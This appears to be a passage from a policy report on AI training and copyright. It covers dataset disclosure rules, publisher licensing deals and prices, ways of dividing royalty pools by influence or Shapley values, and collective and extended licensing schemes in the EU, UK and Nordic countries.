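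A developer that scraped ten million domains would list only one million of them. A large newspaper will probably find its name, but a small site may not, and a photographer learns almost nothing from seeing a social network on the list. The Commission recommends that developers tell owners more about particular domains on request, but doesn't require it. The trade association News Media Europe called the summary "alarmingly superficial" (quoted in Jensen, 2026, *Copyright enforcement in the artificial intelligence environment*). It wants developers to name every domain, separate licensed datasets from unlicensed ones, and answer owners' requests by a deadline or face penalties.

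California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires even less detail about the web. Developers of generative AI systems released since 2022 must post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners, their approximate size, whether any of the data is under copyright, and whether the developer bought or licensed it. A developer doesn't have to list works or websites, so a writer may learn only that it used copyrighted material from the public web, which the writer probably assumed already.

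The United Kingdom has no such duty. Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights* asked for one in 2026 and gathered more than 10,000 signatures. The government answered in August that it was reviewing best practice and had not decided whether to legislate.

| Place | Status | Most specific information about the web | Can an owner check a single work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | In force | Top 10% of scraped domains | No |
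| California | In force | Sources or owners of datasets, in summary | No |
| United Kingdom | Under review | None required | No |

### The European Parliament's resolution

On 10 March 2026, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, to call for much stronger rules. Its resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), asks the Commission to propose legislation but doesn't change the law.

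The Parliament gives its reasons in the resolution's recitals and makes its requests in the numbered paragraphs. The two parts differ on disclosure. In a recital, the Parliament says that developers must provide "an itemised list identifying each item" of protected content they trained on, wherever the training took place, and that this information is not a trade secret. In the corresponding paragraph, it asks only for "transparency and source documentation", which developers would give to a trusted intermediary, and for a better version of the existing summary. It also asks for the rules on crawling records to take trade secrets into account. A description of the resolution can therefore make it sound strict or moderate, depending on which part the description follows.

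The Parliament suggests the EU Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers trade marks and designs, as the intermediary. The office would receive the developers' documentation, keep a register of opt-outs and support voluntary licensing in each sector. Under one recital, the office could also notify owners when a developer has used their work.

The European Parliament wants courts to presume that a developer used an owner's work if the developer hasn't fully met its disclosure duties. A photographer whose pictures are on the web would then not have to prove that they were in the dataset, though the developer could rebut the presumption by showing that they weren't. If the photographer won, the developer would also pay reasonable legal costs. Jensen proposes a similar presumption, writing for a committee of the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which is separate from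 the EU.

This presumption puts the burden of proof on the developer, which has the files and could avoid the presumption by disclosing what it trained on. It would be hard to rebut, though. A developer might easily search its text for an article, but proving that no cropped or resized copy of a photograph appears among billions of images would be much harder. If full disclosure means identifying every protected work, hardly any developer could comply, and the presumption would apply to careful and careless companies alike. A duty to list web addresses and datasets would be easier to meet. The presumption concerns only whether a work was used, so a developer could presumably still argue that an exception allowed the use.

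The resolution opposes a global licence that would let developers train their models in exchange for a flat-rate payment. The Parliament wants owners to remain free to refuse and to negotiate payments that reflect the value of their works. It also asks the Commission to look for a way to pay owners immediately for past uses. These requests are compatible because payment for past uses need not give developers permission for future ones.

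The European Commission replied that it would explore further ways to help owners get information and would investigate stronger enforcement, but it did not commit to the presumption. It is finishing a study of an opt-out register that would identify works by their digital fingerprints, so the register could cover copies on other people's websites.

### Trade secrets and cost

Developers object that a detailed list would give away trade secrets. Many of them use similar chips and methods, so choosing better data is one of the main ways to make a better model. Elon Musk's company xAI sued California in December 2025 to block AB 2013, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

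The objection's strength depends on the information disclosed. A rival could learn a lot from the proportions of a developer's sources and the filters it applies, but much less from the fact that it crawled a well-known newspaper. An intermediary could also keep the full list confidential and tell each owner only about that owner's works, much as the studios' lawyers will hold Midjourney's data.

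The cost also depends on what the law requires. A crawler has to know the address of every page it fetches, so a developer can save the addresses cheaply. Common Crawl already publishes an index of its pages. Finding out which pages are under copyright and who owns the rights would cost far more. Developers may also lack good records for older datasets or for data they bought. The British government says that any duty would have to be "workable and proportionate".

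Two bills in the US Congress, neither of which has passed, would divide the burden differently. Shimel explains that the CLEAR Act would make developers file detailed notices about copyrighted training material for a public database, so they would have to do this work even if no one consulted the notices. The TRAIN Act would let an owner subpoena a developer's records if the owner believes in good faith that the developer used their work. Developers would have little to do until an owner asked, but the owner would first need some grounds for suspicion.

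## How a price is set and the money divided

An owner who has an enforceable right and can prove that a developer used the work still needs a price. Anyone who collects one payment for many owners also has to divide it among them. Both tasks are easier for retrieval, where the two sides can count the uses, than for training.

### What developers pay now

Most known payments come from direct licences, and the parties usually keep the terms secret. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a list of more than 40 agreements from the public relations firm Everything-PR, gives a dollar figure for only about one in five. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the two largest sums in the table below, citing unnamed people. To Vima's *Amazon to Pay New York Times at Least $20 Million a Year* reprints the *Journal*'s article on the Amazon deal. TheWrap's *News Corp, Meta Strike AI Content Licensing Deal*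 reports that both companies confirmed the other agreement but not the amount, and Roush (2026), in *Meta, WSJ parent sign AI content licensing deal*, quotes the *Journal* on what it covers. The table's CNN entry comes from Keys (2026), *Google signs AI licensing partnership with CNN*, the Condé Nast and People Inc. entries from Davies (2026), *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*, and the rest from Everything-PR.

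| Owner and developer | Date | Sum | Term | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times, Amazon | May 2025 | $20–25 million a year, reported | Several years | Training and retrieval |
| People Inc., Meta | December 2025 | Flat fee, amount undisclosed | Several years | Use in Meta's AI, details undisclosed |
| News Corp, Meta | March 2026 | Up to $50 million a year, reported | At least three years | Training and retrieval |
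| Folha de S.Paulo, OpenAI | May 2026 | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Retrieval |
| Times of India's publisher, OpenAI | September 2026 | About $5 million a year, reported | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Indian Express Group, OpenAI | September 2026 | About $3 million a year, reported | Undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| CNN, Google | October 2026 | Paid, amount undisclosed | Undisclosed | Includes training |
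| Condé Nast, Meta | Reported November 2026 | Undisclosed | Several years | Undisclosed |

Reported sums can be inaccurate. To Vima's article values the German publisher Axel Springer's three-year deal with OpenAI at $25 million to $30 million or more, while Everything-PR puts it at about $39 million. No figure in the table is known to be a price for training alone. Amazon's fee to the *Times*, for example, covers both training models on its articles and showing summaries and excerpts in products such as Alexa, and outsiders can't tell how much of the fee pays for each.

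Company accounts are firmer evidence. The academic publisher Wiley announced in *Research and AI Momentum, Record Margins and Cash Flow Growth* (2026) that AI brought in $49 million in the year to April 2026, about 3 per cent of its revenue. According to MarketBeat, only $8 million of that was recurring, so Wiley apparently has to win most of its AI income again each year, although most of the four language model developers that buy its content for training have bought more than once. Davies reports that the magazine company People Inc. named Meta and Apple News as significant contributors to $52.7 million of "licensing and other" revenue in one quarter, without saying what either paid.

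The clearest price for a single work comes from a HarperCollins deal. Publishers Weekly's *Agents, Authors Question HarperCollins AI Deal* (2024) reports that the publisher offered $5,000 a book to use selected older nonfiction books in training for three years. The author and the publisher would each get half, and a book would be included only if its author agreed. The *Bartz* settlement paid about $3,000 a book, but as compensation for past piracy. No developer has published a comparable price for an ordinary web page.

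The number of deals is almost as hard to establish as the prices. The British Film Institute counted 79 licensing deals for AI training worldwide between March 2023 and February 2025, according to Screen Global Production's *BFI outlines nine recommendations for UK screen sector in era of AI* (2025). At about the same date, *Platforms and Publishers* (Brown, 2025) listed 100 confirmed AI deals between technology companies and publishers, but its list was not limited to training licences, so the two totals don't conflict. *Outsell AI Licensing Deal Tracker* (Logue, 2026) recorded more than 90 deals in June 2026. In the newest count, the media business writer Rob Kelly had logged 99 public deals by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026).

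Kelly's records also suggest that what developers buy has changed. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but training is now the main purpose of only 40 to 50 per cent. Kelly's June update, Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), includes a former Meta dealmaker's guess that there may be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. If that is roughly right, the published deals are a small and probably unrepresentative sample.

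### Why large owners get most of the deals

Before a developer can use a work under licence, it has to find the owner, check which rights the owner holds, agree terms and pay. These transaction costs hardly depend on how many works the owner has. A deal makes sense only if

*n* × *v* > *c*

where *n* is the number of works the owner can license, *v* is what each is worth to the developer and *c* is the cost of making the deal. Suppose a web page is worth 50 cents and a negotiated contract costs $20,000 in lawyers' time. The owner then needs more than 40,000 pages. An automated sign-up costing $20 would reduce that to 40 pages, which is still more than many people have published.

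News Corp can license dozens of newspapers in one contract. Music rights are even more concentrated. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) reports that the three largest music companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, each licensed the start-up Klay to train its models on their music. No comparable group of companies controls the text on the web. IPWatchdog's *AI and Copyright* adds that neither buyers nor sellers have good information about what the data is worth.

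A large owner can also afford to sue. Everything-PR lists five companies, including News Corp, CNN and Reddit, that license their content to one AI company while suing another. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said in November 2026 that the company would try to get AI companies to pay, and that otherwise "we'll sue you". Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that the Brazilian newspaper Folha ended its suit against OpenAI with a commercial deal. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers are in the worst position, because big ones have lawyers and small ones mostly want chatbots to mention them.

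The fees favour large developers too. People Inc. describes its Meta agreement as "all-you-can-eat", so Meta can spread a fixed fee over all its users. A start-up paying the same fee would have to recover it from far fewer. Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* calls these confidential agreements the most visible of three tiers in the market. The sums in the table are a poor guide to what publishers outside that tier can expect. AdNews' *AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry* (2026) quotes Scott Purcell, co-founder of the independent publisher Man of Many, who considers News Corp's deal with OpenAI good business but an exception that others mistake for the norm.

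### Dividing a pool

Developers could avoid millions of separate contracts by paying a share of their revenue into a pool. If their revenue is *R*, the rate is *r* and the pool covers *N* works, an equal division gives each work

*rR* / *N*

With revenue of €10 billion, a rate of 5 per cent and one billion works, the pool is €500 million and each work earns €0.50. A blogger with 300 posts would get €150 and a newspaper with two million articles would get €1 million. Raising the rate to 7 per cent would increase the payment per work to €0.70.

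The number of works that qualify for payment matters more than the rate, because nobody knows how many there are. If every forum comment and holiday photograph qualified, there might be 100 billion works, and each would earn half a cent. Running costs would reduce the payments further. If it cost €2 to check an owner's identity and send the money, paying anyone with 400 works or fewer would cost at least as much as they received.

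Revenue is also open to dispute. A company that sells an AI assistant as part of its office software can attribute most of the price to the word processor. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, suggested an interim fee of 5 to 7 per cent of generative AI companies' worldwide revenue. Open Future's *Licensing, Levies, and the Limits of Copyright* (2025) objected that he had not said whose revenue would count or from which activities.

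An equal share per work also pays as much for a haiku as for an encyclopedia. An imaginary pool of €1,000 shows how much the choice of rule matters. One owner has written a novel of 100,000 words. A news site has 100 articles of 500 words each, and a content farm has 10,000 machine-written pages of the same length, which are assumed for now to qualify too.

| Rule | Novelist | News site | Content farm |
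|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share per work | €0.10 | €9.90 | €990 |
| Share per word | €19 | €10 | €971 |
| Share per word, with the farm's words counting a hundredth | €500 | €250 | €250 |

Dividing the money by word count gives the novelist more, but the farm still gets nearly all of it, and a photographer would get nothing. Weighting the words by quality completely changes the split, and so does the choice of weight. If the farm's words were weighted at a thousandth instead of a hundredth, the farm would get €32.

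Developers already judge quality when they decide how often to use each source. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, the company trained the model on all of Wikipedia 3.4 times, but used less than half of a much larger collection of filtered web pages. A word in Wikipedia therefore counted nearly eight times as much as a word on one of those web pages. Using these figures to weight payments would cost little, and OpenAI chose them to improve the model, not to favour any owner. But if money depended on them, a developer could give more weight to works that it owned or had licensed cheaply. The figures also measure usefulness to a model, so a clear guide to tax forms might earn more than a great poem.

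One collective licence for retrieval, with Yahoo as its first customer, already pays publishers by use. Deck (2026) reports in *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model* that a publisher's share depends on how much of its content an AI product uses, how the product uses it, and whether the product credits the publisher. Content used only to check a fact may earn less. A retrieval system can log these details, but for training, researchers have to estimate each text's contribution from the model itself.

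### Measuring influence on the model

Retraining the model without each work would measure its contribution directly but cost far too much. An influence function instead estimates the result from the finished model. For a training text *z* and an answer *q*, the estimate is

influence ≈ ∇L(*q*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

L is the model's prediction error. ∇L(*z*) lists how much the error on the training text would change if each of the model's weights moved slightly, and ∇L(*q*) does the same for the answer. If the two lists are similar, adjusting the weights to predict the text better also makes the answer more likely. H describes how sharply the error over the whole training set rises as the weights move away from their final values. Its inverse reduces the effect of changes that would raise that error sharply. A positive result means the text helped produce the answer.

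H has an entry for every pair of weights. For a model with a billion weights, that means a billion billion entries, so researchers use approximations. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied one to models with up to 52 billion weights. For the answers they examined in the largest model, the most influential 1 per cent of training passages accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total influence. A system that paid only the owners of those passages would therefore often leave out most of the influence on an answer.

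In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024), Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google searched a training set of more than 160 billion tokens for the passages that most influenced a model's factual answers. Many of those passages didn't state the fact in question, and an ordinary keyword search was better at finding passages that did. If payment depended on influence, a newspaper that uncovered a fact might therefore earn less than a page that only made the model more likely to guess it. That would be reasonable if the aim is to pay for effects on the model, but strange if the aim is to reward reporting.

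Influence scores also don't have to add up to a fixed total, which makes them awkward for dividing a pool of money. Shapley values, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to share the gains from cooperation, do add up to the total gain. Suppose training on either of two newspapers' reports of the same flood raises a model's test score by 10 points, and training on a blog about another subject raises it by 2. Removing one newspaper wouldn't lower the score, because the other has the same facts. If owners were paid only for what the model would lose without their work, both newspapers would get nothing.

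An owner's Shapley value is the average of what it contributes when the three owners are added in every possible order. Each newspaper adds 10 points in the half of the orders where it comes before the other and nothing in the rest, so its average is 5. The blog always adds 2, so the shares total 12, the full gain. Dividing the full gain this way is a big advantage on the web, where almost every page has a substitute and a developer could otherwise offer each owner next to nothing.

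An exact calculation needs the model's score for every combination of owners, which for 30 owners means training more than a billion models. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024), by Jiachen Wang and colleagues, describes a method that needs only one. At each step of training, it estimates how much each text reduces the model's error on a test set. In tests on models far smaller than commercial ones, about 16 per cent of a well-known, already cleaned dataset had a negative value, meaning that those texts made the model worse. A payment scheme would presumably pay their owners nothing, even though the developer had copied their work too.

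Somebody also has to choose the test set. Textbooks will earn more if it consists of science questions, and novels if it consists of dialogue. A scheme could limit both the computation and the arguments by calculating Shapley values for a few large groups, such as news, books and music, and dividing the money within each group by a simpler rule.

### Gaming the payout

Any rule that pays for works gives people a reason to produce works just to collect the payment. If a model can write a web page for a tenth of a cent, ten million pages would cost €10,000 to make. Adding them to the €500 million pool would increase the number of works by 1 per cent and earn their owner about €4.95 million. If enough people did this to bring the total to ten billion works, the payment per work would fall from €0.50 to €0.05.

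Contributors can raise their payments by padding their work if they are paid by the word, or by tailoring it to the scoring program if they are paid by quality. Shapley values reward copying. If one of the two newspapers in the flood example registers its report again under a second name, three identical sources share the 10 points. The honest newspaper's share falls from 5 to 3.3 and the other's rises to 6.7. Influence scores can also be manipulated. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (2024), Xinhe Wang and colleagues tried to raise an imaginary contributor's payment by altering the data it supplied. One method, which exploited the tendency of unusual examples to get high scores, increased the payment by 185 to 643 per cent.

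Paying for actual use is harder to exploit, but the use can still be faked. In 2024, American prosecutors charged the musician Michael Smith with using AI to generate hundreds of thousands of songs and using automated programs to play them billions of times. They said this earned more than $10 million in streaming royalties. A website's owner could likewise inflate its payments by sending a chatbot large numbers of questions that only that site answers.

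Most of the available defences also hurt honest owners. A pool could exclude machine-written pages, but software can't reliably identify them. It could accept only works published before the scheme began, but that would shut out new writers. Since 2024 Spotify has paid royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 plays in the previous year, which makes uploading huge numbers of songs less profitable but leaves many small musicians earning nothing. Removing duplicates is the least harmful measure. Developers already do it for technical reasons, although a model can cheaply reword a page to get past simple checks.

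### How tribunals set rates

Several countries have tribunals that set copyright fees when the two sides can't agree. They usually start with a price from a similar market and adjust it. In the United States, jukebox operators paid nothing to perform music until 1978, when Congress introduced a fee of $8 a year per machine. Because no market price had ever existed, the Copyright Royalty Tribunal looked at what other businesses paid to play music and what jukebox operators paid abroad, then raised the fee in stages to $50. A federal appeals court upheld the increase in 1982.

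The tribunal's modern successor is the Copyright Royalty Board, a panel of three judges. For online radio, the judges ask what a willing buyer and a willing seller would have agreed. Both sides must produce relevant contracts, so the judges can see prices that the public can't, and they can adjust those prices. When they set subscription rates for 2016, they considered deals between record companies and on-demand streaming services that pointed to about $0.0025 a play. The major record companies hardly compete on price in those deals, because an on-demand service needs all of their catalogues. So the judges took off 12 per cent and arrived at $0.0022. David Strickler, one of the judges, contributed an article on identifying an "effectively competitive" market to *Past, Present and Future of Copyright Licensing* (2025), a symposium issue of a Columbia Law School journal.

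A tribunal setting a rate for AI training could start with deals like News Corp's, but would have to adjust them substantially. It would need to subtract what the developer paid for retrieval and for access to well-organised files. It would also have to consider that the parties bargained without knowing whether training needed a licence. If both thought there was an even chance that it did, a developer might have paid only half what it would have paid had the need for a licence been certain. On the other hand, a price that News Corp won by threatening to sue may be too high for an owner who couldn't make such a threat.

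If no existing deal is similar enough to use as a guide, economists can model the bargain. In the Copyright Royalty Board's proceedings on songwriters' streaming royalties for 2018 to 2022, experts on both sides used Shapley values. The calculation was easy because it involved only a few groups, such as streaming services, record companies and music publishers. The experts still reached different results because they made different assumptions about how much each group needed the others.

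The tribunal must then choose what to charge for. In 1985 Australia's Copyright Tribunal set a rate of 2 cents for each page that schools copied, and schools could count or sample their copying. A fee per token of training data would be equally easy to calculate, but a developer would pay the same for a failed model as for a successful one. A percentage of revenue avoids that problem, but owners get nothing until the model makes money. The Copyright Royalty Board has combined the two approaches for music streaming by requiring a percentage of revenue, with minimum payments based on the number of subscribers.

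These proceedings can take years. After an appeal, the Board didn't finish setting the songwriters' rates for 2018 to 2022 until August 2023. AI developers replace their main models much faster than that, so a tribunal would probably have to order provisional payments and correct them later.

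## Collective licences that owners join or may leave

A blogger with 300 posts can't negotiate with Meta, and no tribunal would hold a hearing just to set a price for them. Collective management organisations (CMOs) have served owners in this position since the 19th century, when composers began to license public performances of their music together. If 1,000 publishers each dealt with 20 developers, they would need 20,000 contracts, whereas a CMO would need 1,020, one with each publisher and each developer.

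### From mandate to payout

A CMO needs a mandate, which is an owner's permission to license particular works for particular uses. In the United Kingdom, publishers give this permission to Publishers' Licensing Services (PLS) and authors give it to the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society. The two bodies jointly run the Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which sells licences to schools, companies and public bodies. A licensee pays a fee and may then copy from the whole catalogue, within limits, without asking each owner. CLA gathers data on what people copied, and the fees, less running costs, go through the two bodies to authors and publishers. Little comparable data exists for AI training, so a CMO would have to use one of the rough rules for dividing a pool.

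A mandate to license photocopying doesn't necessarily extend to AI. PLS therefore consulted its publishers about a training licence in June 2025, according to ALPSP's *CLA generative AI training licensing* (2025). Gervais and Finlay (2026), in *Collective Management*, expect CMOs elsewhere to need clearer mandates for AI too. A publisher can't pass on a right that its authors kept, so disputes over which rights old book contracts gave publishers also arise within CMOs.

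### Four licences on offer

Many licences advertised for AI don't let anyone train a public model. The Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), an American CMO for text, added AI rights to its annual business licences in 2024. These let a drug company use its own software to summarise journal articles for its staff, but they wouldn't let OpenAI train ChatGPT. In 2025 CCC announced plans for a separate licence to train systems that outsiders use. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright Licensing Agency updates licence terms to cover workplace generative AI use* (2025) explains that CLA's workplace licences have covered prompts since May 2025 but restrict what staff may do with the output. The licences don't allow training or fine-tuning.

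CLA has also been preparing a training licence, which it first promised for the third quarter of 2025 and later for 2026. Its general counsel, Serena Dederding, told a committee of the UK Parliament that the licence would cover text only, for training, fine-tuning and retrieval. In March 2026, PLS began asking publishers to join. Tobitt reports in *New AI licensing scheme helps smaller publishers strike deals with platforms* that the aim is an online store where developers can get content for a fee. Publishers choose which works to include and for which uses, according to the law firm Wiggin. Gervais and Finlay, whose paper CCC published, describe CLA's licence as already launched. Publishers can sign up, but the store also needs enough content to attract developers.

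Two European music collecting societies offer licences for training public models. STIM, which represents Swedish songwriters and music publishers, launched what it called the world's first collective AI licence for music in September 2025. The first licensee was Songfox, a Stockholm start-up that lets people make songs with AI. GEMA, STIM's German counterpart, had published its terms a year earlier. It asks for 30 per cent of a provider's net income from generating music, with a minimum payment, and a share of what the generated songs earn later. GEMA had no such agreement with OpenAI or Suno when it sued them. According to Lewis Silkin's *Copyright owners v AI developers* (2026), GEMA brought its lyrics case as a test case to start licensing talks.

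| CMO | Works | Uses | Price basis | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLA (UK), training licence | Text that publishers and authors opt in | Training, fine-tuning, retrieval | Licence fee | Publisher sign-up since March 2026 |
| CCC (US), annual licence | Text from participating owners | AI use inside the licensee's business | Annual fee | On sale since 2024, to businesses |
| STIM (Sweden) | Songs, but not recordings | Training and AI music services | Fees and a share of revenue | Launched September 2025, first with Songfox |
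| GEMA (Germany) | Songs, but not recordings | Training and AI music services | 30% of net income, with a minimum | Terms published September 2024 |

GEMA's rate is several times the 5 to 7 per cent that Axel Voss suggested for all types of creators combined. A music generator depends on songs far more than a chatbot does, but record companies would want their own share on top of GEMA's. The price could rise further if CMOs charge separately for several activities. Koda's *Nordic music organisations* (2025) announced joint principles from five Nordic music CMOs. According to TONO, the Norwegian CMO, the five want to license training a model, providing a service with it, and using the music it generates.

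Few developers have bought such licences. In 2025 the Council of the EU surveyed member states on licensing and reported that CMO licences for AI training remain rare. According to LexisNexis, most respondents blamed developers' unwillingness to negotiate. A developer that expects to win on fair use, or to rely on the EU's text and data mining exception, has little reason to pay a CMO.

### The coverage problem

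A voluntary collective licence gives a developer limited protection because it covers only the owners who joined. Suppose an American developer trains on a million registered books and takes a licence that covers 95 per cent of them. If a court then finds that training wasn't fair use, the owners of the other 50,000 books can claim statutory damages of $37.5 million at the ordinary minimum, and up to $1.5 billion even if the infringement wasn't wilful. A licence covering 95 per cent of the text on the open web is unrealistic. Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* points out that the owners least likely to join are small independent creators who don't know about the scheme or lack the time for it.

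A collective licence may also cover only part of a work or page. A developer that trains on recordings needs the record companies' permission as well as STIM's. IPTC (2025), a standards body for news media, points out that a newspaper joining a CMO can offer its articles but often not the photographs beside them, which it may have licensed only for restricted uses.

A developer could avoid claims from owners outside a collective licence by training only on licensed works. This is more realistic for music models than for general language models, because a few organisations control most of the commercially valuable songs. The collective management organisation that grants the licence could also promise to cover such claims, but it would not know how many owners might bring them.

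### How the Nordic countries covered non-members

Swedish broadcasters had the same problem in the 1950s. They held licences from the composers' CMO but also played music by people who hadn't joined, because checking every song cost too much. The CMO guaranteed to pay any outsider who complained, but the broadcasters were still infringing copyright and risked criminal penalties. They asked for a compulsory licence, but the owners' organisations and the committee drafting the new law thought that went too far.

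*Extended Collective Licensing for Use of Copyrighted Works for Machine Learning* (Axhamn, 2025) traces the extended collective licence to a compromise that the Nordic countries adopted in the early 1960s. If a representative collective management organisation and a broadcaster freely agreed terms, the law extended their agreement to similar works by non-members. A non-member had a right to be paid and could forbid the use.

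The Nordic countries later applied the model to photocopying in schools. Nobody could track every page that teachers copied, so schools often paid a lump sum, and the CMO's members decided how to divide it. To stop members from favouring themselves, legislators required the CMO to treat non-members equally. A non-member who could prove how much of her work schools had used could also claim individual payment. In 2008 Denmark added a general provision that lets a CMO and a user define a new area of use, and Sweden followed in 2013.

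The legislation backed a system that already worked. In Queen Mary University of London's *Extended Collective Licensing for AI Training*, three Swedish practitioners describe the history as "First came the organisations, then the agreements, and after that the regulation". They add that few owners opted out and that the state encouraged owners to join collective management organisations. Most owners of web text used for AI training have no such organisation, and there are hardly any agreements to extend.

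### The first AI agreements in Norway and Denmark

Norway has come closest to using this licensing model for training. In December 2025 its National Library agreed to pay Kopinor, a CMO for published works, 45 million kroner a year (about $4.5 million) to train Norwegian language models on newspaper text. According to Digi.no's *Første språkmodeller trent på norske aviser*, the library launched the first models in August 2026, and the government funds the payments to newspapers. Anyone may use the models for free under the library's licence terms.

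Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) covers owners whom Kopinor represents. It extends to other owners only if the Norwegian Industrial Property Office approves Kopinor as their representative. To reach a deal, the parties had to exclude pictures, magazines and the trade press, and rule out specialised models that could deliver news services in competition with the newspapers. The library can't pass the training texts to other developers.

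Owners can withdraw their works at any time, but only from future training. Every three months the library must delete articles that owners list for reasons such as defamation or privacy. If too many owners leave, the library can end the agreement or renegotiate the price, because it needs a representative mix of texts. Kopinor bears most of the risk that an outsider will claim money for a use the library has paid for. If the law on extended licences turns out not to cover the use, Kopinor and the library split the cost.

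The agreement is limited evidence about scraped data because one clause lets the library start from a base model that someone else has trained, and the agreement doesn't affect that earlier training. Norwegian newspapers may therefore be paid for improving a model whose first developer paid nobody for the web pages used to train it. The buyer is also a public institution with a legal and political reason to pay, which a commercial developer that can train in the United States doesn't have.

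Denmark approved its first extended licence for AI on 8 December 2025, for the text CMO Tekst & Node. The licence covers teaching and administration in schools and the internal AI tools of companies and institutions, according to *First extended collective licence approval for text and data mining* (Foged, 2026), so it is closer to CCC's business licence than to a licence to build ChatGPT. The culture ministry's approval, *Godkendelse af Tekst & Node i henhold til ophavsretsloven* (Kulturministeriet, 2025), covers only works whose owners are based in Denmark. Tekst & Node wants to add foreign works once it has agreements with CMOs abroad.

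### Article 12 and the open web

Article 12 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows member states to have extended licences but doesn't require them to. States must limit these licences to well-defined areas where getting permission from each owner would be so burdensome that a deal is unlikely. Getting permission from each owner of scraped web data would easily be that burdensome. It is harder to show that the data forms a well-defined area, because "everything a crawler can fetch" includes poems, product manuals, holiday photographs and court reports. A state could define a narrower area, such as Danish newspaper articles, but the licence would then cover less of the web.

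The CMO must also be sufficiently representative of the owners of the relevant type of work in that country. Axhamn reads Swedish law as requiring it to represent a majority of the authors whose works are used in Sweden in the area concerned, while Danish law requires it to represent a substantial part of the owners. Whether a CMO meets the test depends on which owners the state counts. An organisation with 5,000 of a country's 6,000 professional journalists is plainly representative for newspaper articles. If the licence also covers blogs and forum posts, those 5,000 are far outnumbered by millions of amateurs who have never heard of the organisation. Many of those amateurs would be happy with credit or with no AI use at all, whereas professionals would probably negotiate for money.

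Most pages in a large web dataset also come from abroad. CMOs traditionally cover foreign works through agreements with sister organisations, and Tekst & Node plans to do the same. These agreements can cover a British novelist who belongs to a CMO at home, but not an Indian student's physics notes or an American's restaurant reviews, because no sister organisation represents those authors either.

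Even if a CMO's rules require equal treatment of members and outsiders, members may benefit more in practice. Suppose a developer pays €10 million for a licence, and members own a fifth of the works. If each work earns the same amount, members are due €2 million and outsiders €8 million. If the owners of only a tenth of the outside works claim their share, €7.2 million remains unclaimed. EU law lets a CMO treat money as undistributable after about three years if it has tried to find the owners. Its members then decide what to do with the money, within limits set by national law. They could control more than three times what their own works earned. A state could prevent this by requiring the CMO to put unclaimed money into a fund for all creators or to lower the fee.

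Article 12 also requires the CMO to publicise the licence a reasonable time before anyone uses the works. The CMO doesn't have to inform each owner personally, and Axhamn thinks a notice on its website should generally be enough. Swedish composers know which organisation licenses their songs and can look there, but a Brazilian blogger has no reason to read a Danish CMO's website. In 2016 the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a French scheme for out-of-print books partly because it didn't ensure that authors learned about it. Article 12, adopted three years later, settles what notice the directive requires, but a public notice that almost nobody affected will see is weak evidence of consent. The same objection counted against the Google Books settlement.

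Finally, non-members must be able to exclude their works easily and effectively at any time. An owner can exclude her work from future datasets but not from a finished model, and she may have to find every copy of it on other people's sites. A Spanish draft decree of November 2024 would have made developers stop using a work within ten working days of an opt-out, but Wolters Kluwer notes that it didn't explain how this would work for models already on the market. The government withdrew the draft two months later after authors' organisations opposed it. An extended licence also applies only in the country that adopts it, so a developer would need up to 27 of them to cover the EU, and an owner who wanted to leave might have to opt out 27 times.

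The EU's commercial mining exception creates another difficulty, because a CMO has nothing to sell where Article 4 lets a developer copy a work for free. An extended licence for that copying can therefore matter only for owners who have reserved their rights. The Nordic model was designed to bring in owners who do nothing, but in the EU those owners have already lost the right to be paid for ordinary mining. An owner who wants to keep her work out has to object twice, once to the exception and once to the licence. Foged stresses that forgetting the second objection does less harm than forgetting the first, because an owner under the licence still gets a share of the fee.

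The licence could still cover uses outside the exception, such as the memorised songs in the Munich cases or some kinds of retrieval. In *Licensing works for AI*, Still (2026) asks whether Nordic CMOs comply with the EU directive on collective management when they also license uses the law already permits. A developer may be willing to pay for certainty while the scope of Article 4 is in dispute, but a CMO that charges for plainly free uses would give the developer nothing in return. An extended licence would avoid this conflict in the United Kingdom, which has no exception for commercial mining.

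### The case for extended licences

Axhamn argues that if many owners opt out under Article 4, developers will still want the works but can't ask every owner, so relying on individual permission would leave most works unlicensed. An extended licence gives developers permission and pays owners. Unlike a compulsory licence, it begins with a voluntary agreement, and any owner can leave. Nordic legislators also expected negotiation to bring owners more money than a compulsory licence would. The Swedish practitioners say the alternative to an extended licence is often no licence and no payment.

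They also see flexibility as an advantage. Legislators can take years to amend an exception, while a CMO and a developer can revise their contract when the technology changes. The contract can also cover a model's output, which the mining exceptions don't. NOPA (2026), the Norwegian society of composers and lyricists, told the European Commission that CMOs can license efficiently at scale and keep creators in a meaningful position in the market.

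These arguments are persuasive for professional works in a country with strong CMOs. Axhamn accepts that a lack of established, reliable CMOs could be a structural obstacle elsewhere. The claim that owners keep control is much weaker for the open web, because owners can't exercise control unless they know about the licence. Supporters can reply that an uninformed blogger now gets neither control nor money, and that an extended licence at least sets some money aside for her. But if she never claims it, she is no better off, and the developer has gained permission to use her work.

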